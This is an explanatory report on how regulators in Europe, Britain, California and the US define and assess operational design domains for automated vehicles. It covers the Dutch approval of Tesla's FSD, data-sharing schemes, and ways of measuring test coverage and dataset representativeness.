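The ODD is part of the safety case, but the negotiators did not agree on a common way to describe it. A list catalogued by GlobalAutoRegs includes an "ODD description taxonomy" among the topics missing from the original texts. Two manufacturers' ODDs could therefore be as hard to compare as two OpenODD files with different taxonomies. A guidance document, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, advises on defining the ODD and includes templates for reporting from the field.

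Some of the drafting disputes concern combinations of conditions, such as rain on a ring road at night. The UN text mentioned links between ODD "parameters". In April 2026, WMG, an engineering department at the University of Warwick, proposed changing this to "attributes and their respective values", as recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Linking rain and speed as attributes shows only that one affects the other, but linking their values can express a rule that an official can check, such as a maximum speed of 60 kilometres per hour when rainfall exceeds 2.5 millimetres an hour.

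According to GlobalAutoRegs' page on the companion text, WMG also proposed that the text mention traffic behaviour separately, because the ODD does not define how traffic behaves. Two cities can have the same roads, weather and traffic density but differ in how often drivers stop for a pedestrian at the kerb. A safety case transferred from one city to the other because their ODDs match would miss this difference.

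It is also unclear how authorities will assess everything that manufacturers submit. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in September 2026 the United Kingdom identified requirements in the regulation that have no assessment provisions, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. From 2026 to 2028, a working group will take up unresolved issues, and a separate workshop on implementing the rules first met in October.

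Regulators also have to decide what manufacturers should measure once vehicles are in service. Crashes are too rare to give early warning, so the European Commission presented research on more frequent signs of danger, such as following too closely. The research tested these signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP 2, an American study of instrumented cars. Distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Because normal driving is so much more common than crashing, even this measure could produce many false alarms. The cars in SHRP 2 were also driven by people, so the results don't establish whether the same signs predict crashes involving an automated driving system.

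China's representative told the negotiators in January that China had based its own rules on the draft global technical regulation and added more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The resulting mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

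### Great Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 refers to "locations and circumstances" instead of an ODD. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. The government's authorisation then specifies the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle may drive itself. This gives the declared conditions legal force, but the Act does not specify how to measure them.

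Each authorised vehicle has a company responsible for how it drives. The government can require the company to collect and share information, and the Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information or to give false information about safety. Ministers must monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish the findings every year.

The government consulted in 2026 on a Statement of Safety Principles, which will set the standard for judging safety. Under the Act, the principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This benchmark is stricter than the average driver and harder to quantify, because crash statistics do not record which drivers were careful. Someone has to estimate how often a careful driver would crash in the same locations and circumstances as the automated vehicles, which requires exposure data for both human drivers and automated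 vehicles.

### California

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and deploying autonomous vehicles. Its *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the rules adopted in 2026, requires companies to include the operational design domain (ODD) when they describe their safety case for driverless testing or deployment, but not for testing with a driver on board.

California's definition of the ODD closely follows J3016 but omits the word "geographical". J3016 lists "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions", while California lists "environmental, and time-of-day restrictions", and the leftover comma suggests that a word was removed. The list is not exhaustive, so a company can still declare a geographical limit. As in Europe, the definition has no units or thresholds.

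The safety case also describes how the vehicle will serve the public, which may include the expected fleet size and a list of likely hazards. It covers the testing process, and may explain how the tests address unsafe scenarios that the company has not yet identified. The rules for remote assistance are more exact. The company must give the average and maximum communication delay between the vehicle and the assistant, and describe the tests showing that operations can cope with those delays. The DMV does not necessarily receive figures for operating conditions such as rain.

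California's safety-case definition covers only the "non-proprietary aspects" of system design, whereas a European official can inspect confidential analysis at the company. Leaving out design secrets makes California's description easier to share but gives the DMV less to check it against.

The DMV can request more information after an incident, and a company must reapply to change certain operating parameters of its driverless tests. The rules also define an "imminent hazard", the phrase regulators used about Waymo's freeway rides. It means an operating condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the vehicles keep driving before an investigation is complete. The definition does not require an estimate of the failure rate.

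Authorities also send some information to the developer. During an emergency, they can send a message that marks out an area, and the developer must direct its vehicles to leave or avoid it. In NIST's terms, this is an entry in the Actual layer.

### US federal rules

Because manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, NHTSA learns about driving conditions mainly after crashes. Under a standing order first issued in 2021, companies must report crashes that meet certain criteria if an ADS was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The form has fields for the type of road, its surface, the lighting, the weather and whether the vehicle was inside its ODD. NHTSA uses the reports to look for defects.

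The form describes the conditions of each crash better than Europe's annual totals do. But the order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drove in those conditions, so readers cannot calculate a crash rate for rain or darkness from the reports alone.

NHTSA is considering a broader approach, but only as voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in July 2026 it invited comments on possible chapters about safety cases, driving through roadworks and data reporting, with responses due a year later. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would legally require safety cases.

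### Uncertainty that approval leaves open

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the European system never resolves the risks of an ADS at approval. Eriksson extends an existing account of why algorithms are hard to inspect with a reason specific to vehicles. Some of their behaviour emerges only when they interact with an open physical environment, so no laboratory test can reveal all of it. In Eriksson's analysis, the EU responds by limiting driving to an ODD, testing the whole system in scenarios instead of examining individual components, and continuing to test and monitor on public roads. This removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public subjects in an experiment that continues for as long as the vehicles drive, while regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology.

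Under the regulation, once the documents and audits have satisfied the authority, it deems the remaining risk acceptable for entry into service. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety over the vehicle's lifetime. If a manufacturer departs from the prescribed test parameters, data from vehicles already on the road must support its assumptions.

The European Commission considers automated driving systems so complex that manufacturers' documentation must supplement performance requirements and tests. Japan's representative at the UN said in March 2026 that the new texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs. UN News reports that common rules are also meant to build trust and spare manufacturers from having to follow different national approaches. Those are reasons to have common rules, but they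 don't explain why regulators chose this approach.

Eriksson seems right about where the uncertainty goes, but it is hard to see how approval could have removed it. The 30 million hours without a death would have to be accumulated somehow, and new hazards would still appear afterwards. The quality of the monitoring is the weaker point. If regulators accept uncertainty at launch because they expect to learn from the road, they need reports detailed enough to learn from, and annual totals that do not separate wet from dry driving are poorly suited to that.

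### A declared list or a measured space

None of these authorities requires a quantified operational state space, with defined variables, ranges, resolution and exposure. If they ask for an ODD, they ask for a declared set of conditions, and the developer mostly decides how precise it is.

| Authority | ODD information | Form | Test or in-use data | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
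| European Union | Conditions and limits, including seven that the ADS must recognise | One line on the application, with detail in a documentation package | Test results; serious incidents; annual totals per hour or kilometre | Checks the argument, conducts or witnesses some tests, grants approval |
| UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) | ODD and links between its conditions | Safety case, with no common taxonomy | Simulation, track and road tests; reports from service | Assesses the safety case and safety management before approval |
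| Great Britain | Locations and circumstances | Specified in the authorisation | Information that the government requires from the responsible company | Authorises vehicles, monitors them and publishes annual findings |
| California | ODD for driverless testing and deployment | Description of the safety case | Account of testing; information requested after incidents | Grants permits and can restrict them |
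| US federal government | None before sale; whether a crash occurred inside the ODD | Crash report form | Crashes and their conditions, without mileage by condition | Investigates defects and can order recalls |

The EU collects some of the information needed to build a state space. The documentation package must list every variable that the ADS senses or receives, with its working range and an explanation of how it affects the vehicle's behaviour. These are mostly facts about the vehicle's design, so they are competitive information in Griffor's terms. Manufacturers may struggle to explain the effect of each variable in some new systems, though they could still list the inputs and their ranges. Japan told the UN working group in October 2026 that these systems use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from perception to decisions, and that people have limited insight into how such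 a model decides.

Measurements of the environment would be easier to provide. A manufacturer that already counts its kilometres for the annual report could break them down by rainfall, light, type of road and traffic speed, using bands set by the authority. The fleet in the earlier example would then report the same rates in both years, with 60 emergency stops per million kilometres in rain and about one in dry weather. The manufacturer would have to keep weather and traffic data for all its driving, not only for when something went wrong, but it would not have to reveal how its vehicles detect rain.

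## Who may see the data, and on what terms

A robotaxi company might refuse to share a breakdown of its kilometres by rainfall and light, because the breakdown shows where its cars drive, when, and how often they stop. The potential harm to the company depends on which data it shares and who can read them.

### What each kind of data gives away

| Data | A competitor could learn | An attacker could learn | A person filmed could lose | An outside assessor gains |
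|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of roads and weather | Almost nothing | Little beyond what is on a map | Nothing | The conditions a vehicle will meet |
| Declared ODD limits | What the system can handle, and perhaps the next city | Conditions that make the cars pull over | Nothing | A boundary to compare with local conditions |
| Exposure statistics | Where and when the fleet earns its money | Places and hours where cars gather | Little, unless a count is small enough to point to one person | The weights for applying results elsewhere |
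| Scenario libraries | Which situations the company found hard | Situations worth staging | Little, unless the event was unusual | Tests to run on other vehicles |
| Test results | How well the system performs in each condition | Situations in which the car fails | Little, if the tests took place on a track | Evidence of failure rates |
| Raw logs | Sensor layout, driving style and a ready-made training set | Detection errors, frame by frame | Face, number plate and whereabouts | A way to check all the other data |

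Raw logs are the hardest data to set access terms for. The robotaxi that drove into an articulated bus was tracking only the front half of the bus. Its list of detected objects would have looked normal, and an assessor would have needed the camera images to see that the list was wrong.

*Mutual Benefit* (Goedicke, Chyi et al., 2024) distinguishes sensor data from the information that software infers from it, such as the type and path of each object. Companies often develop their own algorithms for this, so two companies may draw different conclusions from the same images. The inferred data therefore reveals more about a company's software, while the images reveal more about the people in the street. Removing only one kind of data to protect the company or the public still leaves the other kind in what is shared.

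Even when faces are blurred, a neighbour may recognise someone from the time, the street corner and a wheelchair. Statisticians often protect privacy by withholding small counts, such as any below ten. Applying that rule to every column would remove the rare conditions that an assessor most needs to know about, such as the three foggy trips in 10,000 from the earlier example. It makes more sense to apply the rule to counts of people but not to counts of weather conditions.

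Shared data could help someone attack a vehicle, but this risk is easy to exaggerate. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, which required no confidential data. Sharing a list of objects that a detector misses would be more dangerous, at least until the company corrects the fault. Software firms commonly fix a security flaw before they publish it, and vehicle developers could do the same if someone outside the company set the deadline.

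### Tesla and the Dutch regulator

In 2026, several of these interests came into conflict in Europe over a system that Tesla marketed as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and has since renamed Tesla Assisted Driving. Tesla's *Article 39*, a public dashboard of safety evidence, classifies the system as Level 2, meaning that a human driver has to supervise it throughout. It is therefore not an automated driving system (ADS), and the European rules for those systems don't apply. But a regulator still had to judge Tesla's evidence about driving on public roads, and outsiders wanted to check that judgement.

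FSD does not fully comply with the UN regulation on driver assistance. Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law lets a national authority provisionally approve such a system if it is as safe as the rules require, and the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD this way on 10 April 2026. According to the Finnish transport agency, Traficom, two of the departures from current law are that drivers may take their hands off the wheel away from motorways, and that the car may match the speed of surrounding traffic when it cannot reliably determine the speed limit.

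According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, Tesla supplied data from test cars using FSD in Europe and from recent Teslas without it, and RDW compared the two. The evidence included 1.8 million kilometres driven with FSD. RDW's data experts checked how Tesla had collected the data and reviewed its statistical analysis. RDW also spent more than 3,000 hours on its own tests, with over 1,000 runs on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and in extreme weather. The assessment took more than 18 months.

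This review was substantial, but the distance driven was modest, at about 1.1 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet must drive 1.6 million miles without a reported crash to show with 95% confidence that it matches the American human crash rate. RDW's conclusion must therefore rest largely on the comparison between the two groups of cars and on its own tests, and it has not published detailed results from either.

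Tesla had been pressing RDW since late 2024 to keep the documents secret, according to Kirkham and Mannes's *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data Secret* (2026). In April 2025, the company sought an assurance that RDW would "never" release one of them (Carscoops, *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go*, 2026). RDW says it withheld the material on its own initiative to protect Tesla's commercial secrets. Regulators in six other European countries, among them Germany, Denmark and Norway, also refuse to release their FSD test data, including what RDW sent them.

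The public knows about these requests only because Reuters obtained the emails under public-records laws. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) summarises the emails, which also show Tesla trying to reduce the review. Tesla called a €365,000 bill for five months of work extremely high and said it would withhold payment until it received an hour-by-hour account. A week after the complaint, an RDW employee invited the company to suggest how the authority might reduce its effort. Tesla also argued that its own test reports should suffice without an inspector travelling to watch the tests, and RDW offered to monitor some of them remotely.

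A reader who has seen the emails but not the results has reason to suspect that the review was poor, but cannot check whether it was. None of this proves that it was, because a company may reasonably question a bill and an inspector can learn a good deal from a video link.

Tesla publishes a great deal of its own evidence. It reports on its dashboard that cars using FSD in North America had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, than Teslas driven manually with active safety features. It acknowledges that these fleet-wide comparisons do not control for weather, road surface, traffic density, time of day or the difficulty of the situation.

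Those omissions could matter a lot. Suppose every car, with or without FSD, has one collision per million kilometres in dry weather and four in rain. If drivers use FSD mostly on dry days, so that rain makes up 5% of its distance, its overall rate is 1.15. If rain makes up 20% of manual driving, the manual rate is 1.6. FSD would appear to have 28% fewer collisions although it had no effect on safety. A difference of that size would not explain all of Tesla's reported reduction, but readers can't tell how much of the reduction comes from driving conditions.

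Tesla's results from tests on fixed routes in six European cities come closer to what an assessor needs, because the company breaks them down by weather and light. Each of the roughly 230,000 tests is one encounter with a road feature such as a crossing or traffic light. Tesla reports no safety-critical events and a pass rate above 99%. At roundabouts, the rate was 98.9% over 6,974 tests, which leaves about 77 failures. A list of those failures, with the conditions and what the car did wrong, would be more useful than the pass rate to both an assessor and a competitor.

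### What the critics and the other governments wanted

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group in Brussels, wrote to RDW within a week of the approval. In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), it then urged the European Commission to take the next decisions openly. The national representatives who decide on EU-wide approval meet in private.

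ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* asks whether anyone has independently shown that the system improves safety and that it introduces no new risks. The group says no public evidence answers either question. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds, told Reuters that publishing RDW's tests and analysis would be in the public interest.

Governments concentrated on the car's behaviour. FSD originally let drivers set a speed up to 50% above the limit. According to Just Auto, the Swedish Transport Administration recommended voting against the system unless Tesla dealt with the speeding. France objected to the speeding and to how the car monitored its driver, and said in September that it would run its own tests.

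Tesla made several concessions, including cutting the speed margin to 10% and tightening its monitoring of drivers. Jakobi adds in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the margin now resets to zero whenever the car starts, and that drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 kilometres per hour.

As of early December 2026, EU governments had not yet voted. The Commission has scheduled the committee meeting for 15 December, and approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany's transport minister backed approval in October, and the French transport minister said on 4 December that France would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). About a dozen countries, mostly smaller ones, already allow the system. Jakobi reports that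 these countries' approvals will lapse after six months if the committee rejects the system.

The speed margin is a design choice, but it was public, so governments and campaigners could argue about it, and Tesla changed it. Nobody outside the authorities could argue about RDW's test results in the same way. Yet much of what outsiders lack is unrelated to Tesla's design. RDW could state how many of its 3,000 hours took place in rain, at night or on rural roads without disclosing any of Tesla's software. In NIST's terms, those hours measure the driving environment. The number of failures in each condition is more sensitive, but RDW could have published the hours alone.

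### Confidential filing

Under confidential filing, the company sends its data to the authority and marks the parts it considers secret. Officials use all of the data, but if a journalist or researcher asks for a copy, someone has to decide whether each claim of secrecy is justified.

The arrangement gives the authority the fullest evidence, and a company that trusts it has less reason to hold things back. It often fails because a company can easily mark everything as confidential. Reuters' *Tesla wants US to withhold all answers on robotaxi deployment* (2025) reports that when NHTSA asked how Tesla's robotaxis in Texas would cope with poor weather, among other things, Tesla claimed confidentiality for every answer. NHTSA replied that federal law limits its release of information that a company has labelled confidential. In August 2025, the agency disclosed that Tesla had answered a further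 inquiry, but there was no public version of the response, according to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025).

A city can be in the same position. Reuters asked Austin for its emails with Tesla about the robotaxis. Tesla's lawyer objected that releasing them would reveal the company's "deployment procedure, process, status and strategy" and cause irreparable harm, according to Reuters' *Tesla seeks to block city of Austin from releasing records* (2025). The city took no position on their confidentiality, but it had to refer the question to the state's attorney general. Some of the emails may well have contained launch plans that a rival would have liked to read, but an objection to the whole correspondence doesn't help anyone separate those from the rest.

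In a lawsuit over federal crash records, Tesla argued that disclosing its hardware and software versions would help competitors assess how its system performs, CBT News reports. That is probably true, but without the version number, an analyst cannot tell whether a crash happened before or after the company fixed the fault that caused it. A coded label would let the analyst group crashes by version without naming the software, though someone might be able to work out the version from the dates.

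A regulator could require companies to file a public version of their data alongside the full one, with a reason for each deletion. The regulator could then publish the public version immediately, and companies would have to do some work to keep anything secret. The regulator would still need staff with the time and expertise to reject bad reasons.

### Public summaries

A company or regulator produces a public summary by counting events, dividing the count by distance driven and publishing the rate. The summary informs readers without showing them logs or people's faces. Problems usually come from the choice of which events to count and what to compare the rate with.

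Tesla gave European regulators American safety statistics for FSD. According to Carscoops, the company compared FSD crashes serious enough to set off an airbag with federal rates that also included milder crashes. It also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is more than 12 years old and lacks many newer safety features. Both choices make FSD look safer. RDW, which used Tesla's European data, says it did not rely on the American statistics.

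In its own summary, RDW reports that nearly 40,000 cars with FSD have driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". With no incidents over that distance, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is about one per 8 million kilometres. But RDW does not define "relevant" in the statement, so it is unclear which incidents the bound covers. The figure also describes the car and its driver together, because a driver who brakes in time may prevent an incident that the software would have caused.

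The authority could fix the categories before the company starts counting. A usable template would define an incident and include the distance driven and the number of incidents in each set of driving conditions. For driver assistance, it would also include how often drivers intervened. RDW already requires monthly reports from Tesla instead of the usual annual ones, so the template would not need a new reporting channel. The table would be only as reliable as the company's count unless the authority audited some of the underlying logs.

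### A trusted third party

Goedicke and colleagues want companies that test on public roads to share data through a trusted entity. They would require detailed information about ordinary driving, and still more about crashes, near-crashes and disengagements (when the automation stops driving and a person takes over). An earlier proposal by Claybrook and Kildare focused on crashes and system malfunctions. Data on ordinary driving would show how many miles vehicles drove in each condition, which NHTSA's crash reports do not.

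Aviation has run systems of this kind for decades. Pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes their names before publishing the reports. NASA is not the aviation regulator, so people can describe an error without sending it to the office that might penalise them. Another programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which Claybrook and Kildare proposed as a model, collects flight data and safety reports from airlines, and MITRE, a non-profit, analyses them. An airline can compare itself with the industry but cannot see a named rival's records.

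For automated vehicles, each company would send its logs to the trusted entity, which would check them, remove personal details and convert them to common definitions. A city could then ask how often the vehicles make emergency stops in rain, and the entity would return a figure without handing over the logs.

A combined figure can still reveal one company's data when few companies contribute to it. Suppose two robotaxi companies operate in a city, and the entity publishes a total of 60 emergency stops over 100,000 kilometres in rain. A company whose own cars made 20 of those stops in 40,000 kilometres can subtract its figures and learn that its rival's cars made 40 stops in 60,000 kilometres, or 667 per million kilometres against its own 500. With ten companies, the same subtraction would give only the average of the other nine.

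Airlines also have less to lose from sharing data than robotaxi companies do. They fly aircraft that other companies designed, so a record of bumpy landings at a particular airport reveals little about an airline's own technology. A robotaxi company usually designs its own driving software, so its driving records reveal information about its main product.

The entity could answer narrower questions, such as whether every fleet in the city stays below a certain rate of emergency stops, instead of publishing totals. That protects the companies better, but the city then has to rely on the entity's competence. If the entity's software misclassifies rain, nobody outside can see the mistake. An independent auditor with access to a sample of logs would help, but would be one more party that has to keep them secure. A store of every company's video would attract thieves, as well as police looking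 for footage to use as evidence.

ETSC wants to borrow a different part of the aviation system. It argues that authorities should treat crashes involving automated and assisted driving more like aviation incidents, with independent investigations and public findings. A software fault in one car is present in every car running the same software, so the findings matter to far more people than those in the crash. Such investigations would work even with only two companies, because the investigator doesn't need to conceal whose car crashed. But they would provide no information about driving in which no crash occurred.

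### Pooled scenarios

Companies can also share the situations their cars have encountered without disclosing how the cars performed. Safety Pool, led by the University of Warwick and the software company Deepen AI, is one database of such scenarios.

Suppose another vehicle cuts in front of a test car. Software converts the recording into positions and speeds, and an engineer removes the video and the location. This leaves a short description with the speed of each vehicle, the gap between them and how long the lane change took. Another company can load it into a simulator, replace the original car with its own and see what happens. Sharing the description poses little risk to the person in the other vehicle, and the recipient does not learn whether the first company's car braked in time.

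The conversion can remove what made the situation dangerous. If the original road was slippery and the description omits friction, the recipient's simulator may use dry-road friction, and the simulated car may pass a test it would have failed on a slippery road.

If a pool grants access according to how many scenarios a company uploads, the easiest way to gain access is to upload a thousand versions of one cut-in, each with a slightly different gap. A company that wants to hide a weakness can leave out the situations in which its cars did badly. Once every developer has the whole collection, a good score may show only that the developer tuned its software to those scenarios, so an authority that uses the pool for approval would have to withhold some of the scenarios from developers.

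Even so, pooling can save a lot of repeated discovery. Return to the 10,000 hazards that a car meets on average once every 100 million miles each. After 10 million miles, a fleet has met about 950 of them. If five such fleets pool their records, the expected number is

10,000 × (1 − e^(−0.5)) ≈ 3,900.

Sharing makes each company's list about four times as long without any extra driving. The benefit on the road is smaller, because about 6,100 hazards remain unlisted. A fleet that perfectly handled every hazard on its own list would meet an unlisted one about every 11,000 miles, or about every 16,500 miles with the shared list.

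### Whether sharing should be compulsory

Goedicke and colleagues base their case for compulsory sharing on research ethics. A company that tests on public roads exposes pedestrians and other drivers to an experiment they did not agree to join. American rules for research on people do not apply directly to most of this testing, because the government does not fund it. Goedicke and colleagues instead use the principles behind those rules, which come from the Belmont Report of the 1970s.

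The principle of respect for persons normally requires informed consent. A passenger can consent before getting into a robotaxi, but a company cannot ask everyone the car might pass. Medical researchers face the same difficulty with unconscious patients. American rules allow some emergency research without consent if the researchers consult the community beforehand and publish enough about the results afterwards. Goedicke and colleagues reason that a public authority can give similar consent for a community, but only if it has the data to understand the risk.

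The Dutch case only half meets that standard. RDW had the data when it approved FSD, but the public did not get the results. The analogy is imperfect because RDW was approving a product for sale that a driver supervises, though other road users still had no say.

The Belmont principle of beneficence requires researchers to minimize harm. If a company finds a dangerous junction during testing and doesn't share what it learned, its competitors have to find the danger with their own cars. The principle of justice concerns who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. During testing, the public shares the risk while the company keeps most of the knowledge, and sharing data gives the public some of the benefit early. Goedicke and colleagues compare this with medical devices, whose makers must report deaths, injuries and serious malfunctions to a database that competitors and the public can read.

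Developers can reply that the data is a large part of what they compete over, as Goedicke and colleagues acknowledge. The leading company has the most to lose, as the hazard example shows. Suppose it has driven 50 million miles and met 3,900 hazards, while a newcomer has driven 1 million miles and met 100. If they exchange lists, the newcomer learns of roughly 3,900 hazards and the leader of about 60. A company that expects to share its discoveries on those terms may send out fewer cars to look for them. It also has to pay for removing faces and answering questions, and its competitors may quote its honest failure counts against it.

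These objections are much stronger against sharing raw logs than against sharing hazard warnings, because logs contain a company's training material and the faces of people who never agreed to be recorded. A warning that a junction is dangerous contains neither, and withholding it can get somebody killed. To address free-riding, a regulator could require every company to report new hazards and charge those that report few, such as newcomers, a larger share of the database's cost.

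## How much of the space the tests have reached

A developer can simulate a hundred thousand scenarios from a shared pool without testing its software in many different conditions, because the scenarios might all be variations on a few dozen cut-ins. Coverage measures express how much of the operational state space a set of tests has reached. Whether a good score is informative about the states between those tested depends on how the vehicle's software behaves there.

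### Counting cells

The simplest way to measure coverage is to divide each dimension into bins and calculate the share of the resulting cells that contain at least one test. With ten bins per dimension, the three-dimensional car-following space has 1,000 cells. Random tests reach new cells quickly at first, but increasingly land in cells that already contain a test. After N random tests, the expected coverage is about 1 − e^(−N/1000), so 1,000 tests reach 63% of the cells and 3,000 reach 95%.

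In the 13-dimensional space that includes surrounding traffic, with its 10 trillion cells, a million tests would cover at most 0.00001%.

These figures depend on the grid. With only two bins per dimension, the same 13 dimensions have 8,192 cells, and a developer could report 100% coverage after 8,192 tests, one in each cell. On the ten-bin grid, those tests would reach less than a billionth of the cells. An authority that sets a minimum coverage threshold, as the European regulation allows, would also have to specify the bins.

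Some cells can never contain a test because their values cannot occur together. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), which draws on European aviation guidance, describes how to shrink the space before measuring coverage. Engineers reduce the number of parameters, work out which ones depend on each other, rule out impossible combinations and divide the rest into bins. They may also drop combinations of negligible probability if the certification authority agrees. This last step raises the coverage figure without any new tests, and it is risky on public roads because many hazards that are individually rare can together pose a substantial danger.

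A cell also counts as reached even if the test in it was too easy to fail. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two cars approaching a merge at the same constant speed, which collide only if their distances from the merge differ by 10 metres or less. If each car starts at a random distance of up to 100 metres, that happens 19% of the time. A car that ignored all other traffic would pass the other 81% of the tests, and those passes would add to its coverage. Li and colleagues therefore want every test to be one that a car would fail if it kept a constant speed.

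### Pairs and triples

Combinatorial coverage is a more modest target than filling every cell. It requires testing every combination of values for each pair of dimensions. Thirteen dimensions form 78 pairs, and each pair has 10 × 10 combinations, for a total of 7,800. Each test covers 78 of them, one for each pair.

A random test contains any particular combination with probability 1/100. After N random tests, the expected number of missing combinations is

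7,800 × 0.99^N,

which falls below one at N = 892. If the average number missing is below one, then at least one set of 892 tests must miss none. The same calculation for triples gives 286,000 combinations and about 12,600 tests, which is easily within reach of a simulator.

Projection coverage applies this idea to existing tests. An analyst plots them all on two dimensions at a time, ignoring the other eleven, and counts how many of the 100 cells contain a test. The coverage is the average count over all 78 pairs of dimensions.

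Both measures can miss a danger that arises only when three conditions occur together. The four tests below use a car-following space simplified to two values per dimension.

| Test | Own speed | Speed of the car ahead | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | High | Long |
| 2 | Low | Low | Short |
| 3 | High | High | Short |
| 4 | High | Low | Long |

Every pair of values appears in at least one test, so pair coverage is 100%. But the tests never combine a fast car, a slow vehicle ahead and a short gap, which is the combination most likely to end in a crash. Covering every triple of values would include it, but could still miss a danger that also required a wet road.

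Tests can also miss changes in conditions over time. In *Towards the definition of metrics for the assessment of operational design domains*, Kaiser, Weber and colleagues (2023) compare a single drive to "an infinitely thin thread" running through the space. A car may have driven in sunshine on one trip and in rain on another without being on the road when rain began, and such transitions often provoke the critical reactions. An ODD also leaves out many details that affect the software, such as a pedestrian's pose or a vehicle's colour. Kaiser and colleagues conclude that covering the ODD is only part of test coverage.

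### Measuring the ODD itself

Kaiser and colleagues treat an ODD as a subset of a product of sets, much as Shakeri does, and measure its size by counting values or adding up ranges. If lanes can be 2 to 4 metres wide and a system needs at least 2.5 metres, its ODD covers 75% of the range. An analyst can then weight the values instead of simply counting them, for example by each road type's share of a country's road length.

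Combining several such figures is harder. In one of their examples, a system can handle 75% of roads judged by lane width and 50% judged by road type. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, chosen to reflect what matters to a customer, its score is 0.7. That score might help a buyer compare two cars, but the share of roads on which the system works is between 25% and 50%, depending on how far the two groups of roads overlap.

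To compare two ODDs, Kaiser and colleagues borrow the Jaccard index from image recognition:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The index is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The imaginary city with the ring road had 12 combinations of conditions, and the car's ODD had 14. They shared 11 out of 15 in total, so the index is 11/15, or 73%. It would matter more to a city that the ODD covers 11 of the city's 12 combinations, or 92%. The index is lower because it also counts combinations that only the ODD includes, which here have fast traffic on streets where the city has none.

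The most useful example is a trip from Aachen to Berlin and on to a town near Munich. A system that handled every part of a motorway would drive about 1,206 kilometres of the trip and hand back control only twice. Suppose the system cannot merge when its lane ends, so the driver has to take over from one kilometre before each such place until 200 metres after it. The distance inside the ODD falls by only 7%, to 1,117 kilometres, but the number of handovers rises to 258, and the longest stretch without one drops from 5.7 hours to about ten minutes. If the ODD also excludes sections without a speed limit, which are common in Germany, 306 kilometres remain.

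A share of distance is therefore a poor guide to how often a system reaches its limits. *Operational Design Domain Metrics (Metrics Episode 11)* (2020), a post on an autonomous vehicle safety blog, recommends tracking how often conditions force a vehicle out of its ODD, how thoroughly the developer has validated the ODD, and how complete the ODD's description is.

### Does the dataset match the place?

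In October 2025, the University of Warwick and Wayve, a developer of AI driving software, announced OASISS, a framework for checking the scenarios that developers use to train and test such software. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes the framework's three steps.

The completeness check tests whether the dataset includes the conditions in the ODD and those the vehicle is likely to meet where it will drive. If a car is not designed for snow but will operate in London, where it occasionally snows, its dataset still needs snowy scenarios so that the developer can check that the car copes safely. The representativeness check compares how often each condition appears in the dataset with how often it occurs in that place. A developer whose dataset falls short on either check can present an acceptability argument, with evidence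 that the system is safe anyway.

European aviation regulators ask for the same two properties. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), the research literature still lacks a full process that satisfies both.

Making a test set more informative about rare conditions may make it less representative. If a fleet meets dense fog on 3 trips in 10,000, a representative set of 10,000 scenarios contains three with fog, which is far too few to learn how the car handles it. Adding 300 foggy scenarios provides that information but overstates how often fog occurs, so the developer has to record the true frequency separately and use it when combining the results.

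Several of the people behind OASISS have since proposed a way to measure the mismatch. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, use the total variation distance

D = ½ Σ |πₖ − θₖ|,

where πₖ is the share of scenarios in category k and θₖ is that category's share of real driving. D equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any group of categories. If half the scenarios have rain but only 20% of driving does, and nothing else differs, D is 0.3. Since nobody knows θₖ exactly, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate it from observed driving and a prior belief. They vary the strength of that belief, which turns D into a range.

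The paper's worked example has 32 categories, formed from two values each for weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed. Its 1,600 artificial scenarios deliberately over-represent bad weather, night and other difficult conditions, yet D is between 0.001 and 0.005, which the paper interprets as a mismatch below 0.5%.

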